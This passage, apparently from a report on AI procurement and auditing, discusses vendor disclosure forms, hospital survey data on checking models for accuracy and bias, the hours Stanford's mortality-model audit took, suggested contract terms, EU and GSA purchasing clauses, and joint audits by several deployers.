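Johnson and colleagues recruited mostly large cities through personal contacts and did not interview vendors, so their study can't show how common these refusals are. Smaller cities probably do worse, since they have less money and fewer specialists.

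### What vendors write when they answer

Many public bodies now send vendors a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a network that American state and local governments set up in 2023, has an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

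Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Answers about performance were just as weak, with 21 forms giving no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products. One vendor answered the performance question with a 70% to 90% reduction in report-writing time, which does not measure errors in the reports.

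The vendors said they wrote so little because they regarded their methods as their main advantage and feared that competitors would use public records laws to get any information the vendors gave a government. Some also said they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. A private hospital or bank can offer to keep a vendor's answers confidential more easily than a city can.

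Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still useful for opening a conversation. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could then ask who does the reviews, what the reviewers look at and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one city said a vendor had given an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap.

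The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes mainly from interviews, and the study did not follow purchases to see whether later conversations produced error rates. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to base a technical evaluation on the forms, and recommend adding audits, pilots and tests.

Narrower questions might also help. A vendor can answer "How do you measure performance?" with a figure for time saved. That figure wouldn't answer a request for a table of true and false positives and negatives in each group, with the dataset named, and if the vendor left the table blank, the buyer would at least know that it had refused.

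### How many hospitals check their models

A hospital can test a model on its own patients without the vendor's figures, but many don't. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's technology survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 62.6% had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 45% had done so for bias. In 2024, the figures were 70.7% for accuracy and 56.9% for bias.

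*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey, 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. It also counts hospitals that used predictive models only outside their record systems, which may explain part of the difference. In its analysis, 46.7% of hospitals checked most or all of their models for accuracy, for bias and again after installation, while 32.6% did none of these for most of their models. Yet 28% of this last group already used generative AI in their record systems.

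The survey shows large differences between types of hospital. These are the shares that had checked all or most of their predictive models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Customer of the leading record-system vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
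| Customer of another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. When they do use it, their patients are about half as likely as patients in health systems to be in a hospital that checks most of its models for bias.

These figures are self-reported by hospitals, and the survey included no question about how thorough the checks were. A hospital that compared one overall measure between men and women could truthfully report that it had checked for bias. About half of hospitals did not respond. Huang and colleagues weighted the answers to account for this but could not correct for differences the survey did not record.

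A hospital can't request a model's test results until it knows who developed the model, and some hospitals may not know. The share that was unsure who had developed its models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, though such a steep rise may partly reflect how people filled in the survey.

### What one audit took

Stanford's health system has published unusually detailed figures on the work an audit takes. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to talk to about end-of-life care. One model was Epic's, a logistic regression with 46 inputs, and the other was Stanford's own, with 13,189 inputs.

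Waiting to see which patients died would have taken a year or more, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. If the answer was no, the team counted the patient as high-risk. It ran the audit in primary care, inpatient oncology and general hospital medicine, which took 145, 88 and 111 hours of work, or 115 on average. The hours for primary care were:

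| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Running a scheme that rewarded doctors with chocolate for answering | 26 |
| Asking doctors for their answers | 25 |
| Working out how many patients the audit needed | 25 |
| Getting ethics approval to link doctors with patients | 9 |
| Answering the questions and recording the answers | 9 |
| Surveying the staff who would decide whether to use the model | 8 |
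| Extracting Epic's scores | 1 |
| Presenting the results | 1 |

Persuading doctors to take part therefore took longer than the analysis. Each audit took eight to ten months because people had other work. The team estimates that a repeat would take about 75 hours, since it wouldn't need the 40 hours spent writing and revising code and slides. AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2022 and would probably shorten the analysis further, but they wouldn't reduce the wait for busy doctors to respond.

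Extracting the scores took an hour, but only an employee with special access to the record system could do it. Epic's model produced new scores every day, but the team could not retrieve old ones, so it used scores from a single day in each setting. The team lost about a quarter of the doctors' answers on hospital patients because it could not match them to an Epic score and the patient's details. Of the ten decision-makers the team surveyed, eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to regular audits, the most common answer, and five named lack of access to data.

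The work did uncover a possible serious fault. Among oncology patients whom doctors considered high-risk, Epic's model flagged 27% overall, but only 2 of the 22 Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 men in that group. The doctors might have overestimated these patients' risk, though Lu and colleagues think it more likely that the model underestimated it. They could not have found this gap by comparing patients only by sex.

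Each audit takes 75 to 115 hours, so a hospital that audited 20 models every year would need 1,500 to 2,300 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee. A large health system can afford that. At a small independent hospital, even one audit would take someone away from other work for two or three weeks.

### Terms to put in the contract

A contract can reduce this work by requiring the vendor to supply what the auditor would otherwise have to reconstruct. Few public contracts do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more.

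The wording matters as much as the subject. Here are invented examples of weak and stronger terms for the surgical risk score or the hiring tool:

| Term | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The vendor tests its product for bias | Before signing and after every update, the vendor supplies the four counts of right and wrong results for each group, and names the target variable and the test data |
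| Changes | The vendor may update the service at any time | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt, filters or input software, and keeps both versions available for testing |
| Logs | Logs are available on reasonable request | The vendor stores the listed fields for every case for four years, and the customer can export them at any time |
| Audits | The customer may read the vendor's audit report | The customer or its auditor may submit real and invented cases in bulk, and may share the results with other customers |
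| Faults | The vendor will make reasonable efforts to fix problems | If the customer shows a gap of more than 10 points between groups, the vendor explains it within 10 days and corrects it within 60 |
| Exit | Either side may end the contract on 90 days' notice | If the vendor misses a deadline for a correction, the customer may leave without a fee, take its logs and have old cases rerun for two years |

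With access to both versions, the hospital can run its regression test before an update reaches patients. From a notice alone, it would learn only when problems might begin. A list of log fields would have helped in the nurse's case and given Stanford's auditors the daily scores they could not retrieve.

Deployers need an explicit right to submit cases in bulk, because an audit can look like an attempt to copy the model. A vendor that builds on another company's model must also get that company's permission, or the company may block the audit traffic.

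The duty to fix faults needs a numerical threshold, which the hospital should set with its sample size in mind. If only 40 patients in the smaller group have had complications, a measured gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance, and the vendor could fairly object. The contract could require the gap to persist in a second sample, or let the hospital combine its data with other customers' data. The hospital should also keep the right to switch the score off immediately, since 60 days is a long time to use a faulty one.

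Buyers can use existing contract language instead of writing it all themselves. The GovAI Coalition publishes a contract addendum that requires vendors to have a plan for AI incidents, fix the problems and give governments a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick individual items from the coalition's templates instead of adopting them whole. An addendum does not help when an employee buys a tool with a city card, so a city also needs to require a review of AI tools, even cheap or free ones.

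### European and American purchasing rules

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides template clauses for public bodies that buy AI. It is a working document and does not represent the Commission's official position. The US counterpart is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The law firm Wiley describes the final text in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

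| | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, for public buyers to attach to a contract | Compulsory in the contracts it covers since 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI, with a lighter version for other systems | Language models, and products in which one is a material feature, if they handle government data |
| Main aim | Buying AI in line with the AI Act | Protecting government data |
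| Information for the buyer | Detailed performance metrics, in the high-risk version | Guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the buyer sets up the model |

The EU clauses fit the surgical risk score better, because the score is based on logistic regression. It isn't a language model, so the GSA clause would not apply to it even in a federal hospital. The metrics come from the high-risk version of the EU clauses, which IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* compares with the lighter one. The high-risk version also has an option to continue risk management after the contract ends. According to Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*, the official commentary suggests including documentation and audit mechanisms even for systems with no clear risks.

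A public hospital could use these clauses now to get information that the AI Act won't require for another year or more, because a contract takes effect when the parties sign it. But the clauses date from before the Act's 2026 amendments, so a buyer has to check their references to the Act. They also leave much of the work to the buyer. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

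The GSA clause is narrower but has more force. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms of the kind cities accept when an employee pays by card. Vendors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and pass most of its requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data.

The most useful part for auditors covers model changes. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) explains that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure, though they may not have the government's bargaining power.

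Even the federal government made concessions in its final text, which includes changes that industry groups had asked for, as Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The June draft had already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A buyer that accepts such an exemption may be told, as the cities were, that performance figures are proprietary, so its contract should state that error rates by group are not trade secrets.

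### Who should do the audit

The staff who chose a product should not judge it alone, because a bad result would reflect on their decision. Someone else should lead the audit and have the power to stop the system. This power determined whether the cities refused a vendor's non-answer or bought the product anyway.

The person leading the audit needs help from several kinds of people. At Stanford, analysts wrote the code, an IT employee extracted the scores, and doctors knew how to get answers from their colleagues. The leader also needs somebody who knows the contract and can demand missing records. Technical knowledge matters even when a vendor cooperates. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures but did not know which values were good enough.

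Hospitals often divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. In the 2024 survey, 74% said more than one group was accountable, and a quarter named four groups. This can bring in different skills, but each group may assume that another has done the evaluation. A hospital can avoid this by making one person responsible for auditing each model and setting a date for the next audit.

Internal auditors have limited independence, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. For a system that decides who gets a job or a loan, the deployer could have an outsider repeat the analysis on the same data. This costs much less than a second full audit because the data are already prepared.

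### The incentive not to look

Fear of liability can discourage deployers, as well as providers, from testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that its hiring tool is biased. A $15,000 audit would certainly find any bias, and correcting it and compensating applicants would cost $200,000. If the tool is biased and the employer doesn't audit it, there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the bias, which would then cost the employer $1 million. The employer's expected cost is therefore $55,000 with an audit and $20,000 without one.

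The expected cost of looking is $15,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $55,000. The expected cost of not looking is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $20,000. An employer that cares only about money will look only if the chance of discovery is above 27.5%. The harm to rejected applicants appears in this calculation only if they find out and complain.

A contract can change the result. If the vendor has to pay $150,000 of the $200,000, looking costs the employer $25,000 and becomes worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes 12.5%. A vendor's promise to pay for any discrimination lawsuit has the opposite effect, because it lowers the cost of not looking. Some cities negotiate over such promises. A buyer that gets one should also commit to regular audits, and the vendor would be sensible to require them.

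Laws that require or reward testing, such as New York City's and California's hiring rules, can also give deployers a reason to audit. A deployer can limit its own temptation to back out by setting the audit date, the measures and the threshold for action before it sees any results, because cancelling an audit that the board has scheduled is harder than never proposing one.

### Audits by several deployers together

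Hospitals that use the same product could share the work and the results. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly suggest that members of the GovAI Coalition could share their experiences with vendors. The coalition already keeps a registry of completed FactSheets, so it could add the error rates that buyers measure themselves.

Sharing code and slides would save a useful but limited amount of labour, because every hospital would still have to extract its own scores and persuade its own doctors. If ten hospitals each repeated Stanford's audit from scratch, they would spend about 1,150 hours. If they developed the code and slides once (40 hours) and each did the remaining 75 hours of local work, they would spend 790 hours, or 31% less.

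The statistical gain from pooling results is larger. Suppose each of five hospitals has 200 patients with complications in group A and 40 in group B, and the surgical score catches 80% of them in group A and 65% in group B. For one hospital alone, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 1 point in group B's favour to 31 points against it, so the vendor could say that the hospital had found nothing. Adding all five hospitals' counts together narrows the interval to about 8 to 22 points against group B. The hospitals need to share only totals, not patients' records.

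Adding the hospitals' counts together makes sense only if they use the same version of the score, the same threshold and the same definition of a complication. It doesn't work if each hospital has trained the model on its own records, as hospitals can with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Each hospital should also publish its own figures, because a pooled total can hide them, as in New York's hiring audits.

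Joint audits would also help deployers bargain. A vendor can ignore one hospital more easily than fifty that have measured the same gap and whose contracts expire in the same year. Governments already buy together through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same poor terms. But if the first buyer gets error rates by group and the right to share them, every later buyer that adopts the contract gets both, including small towns that could never have negotiated such terms alone.
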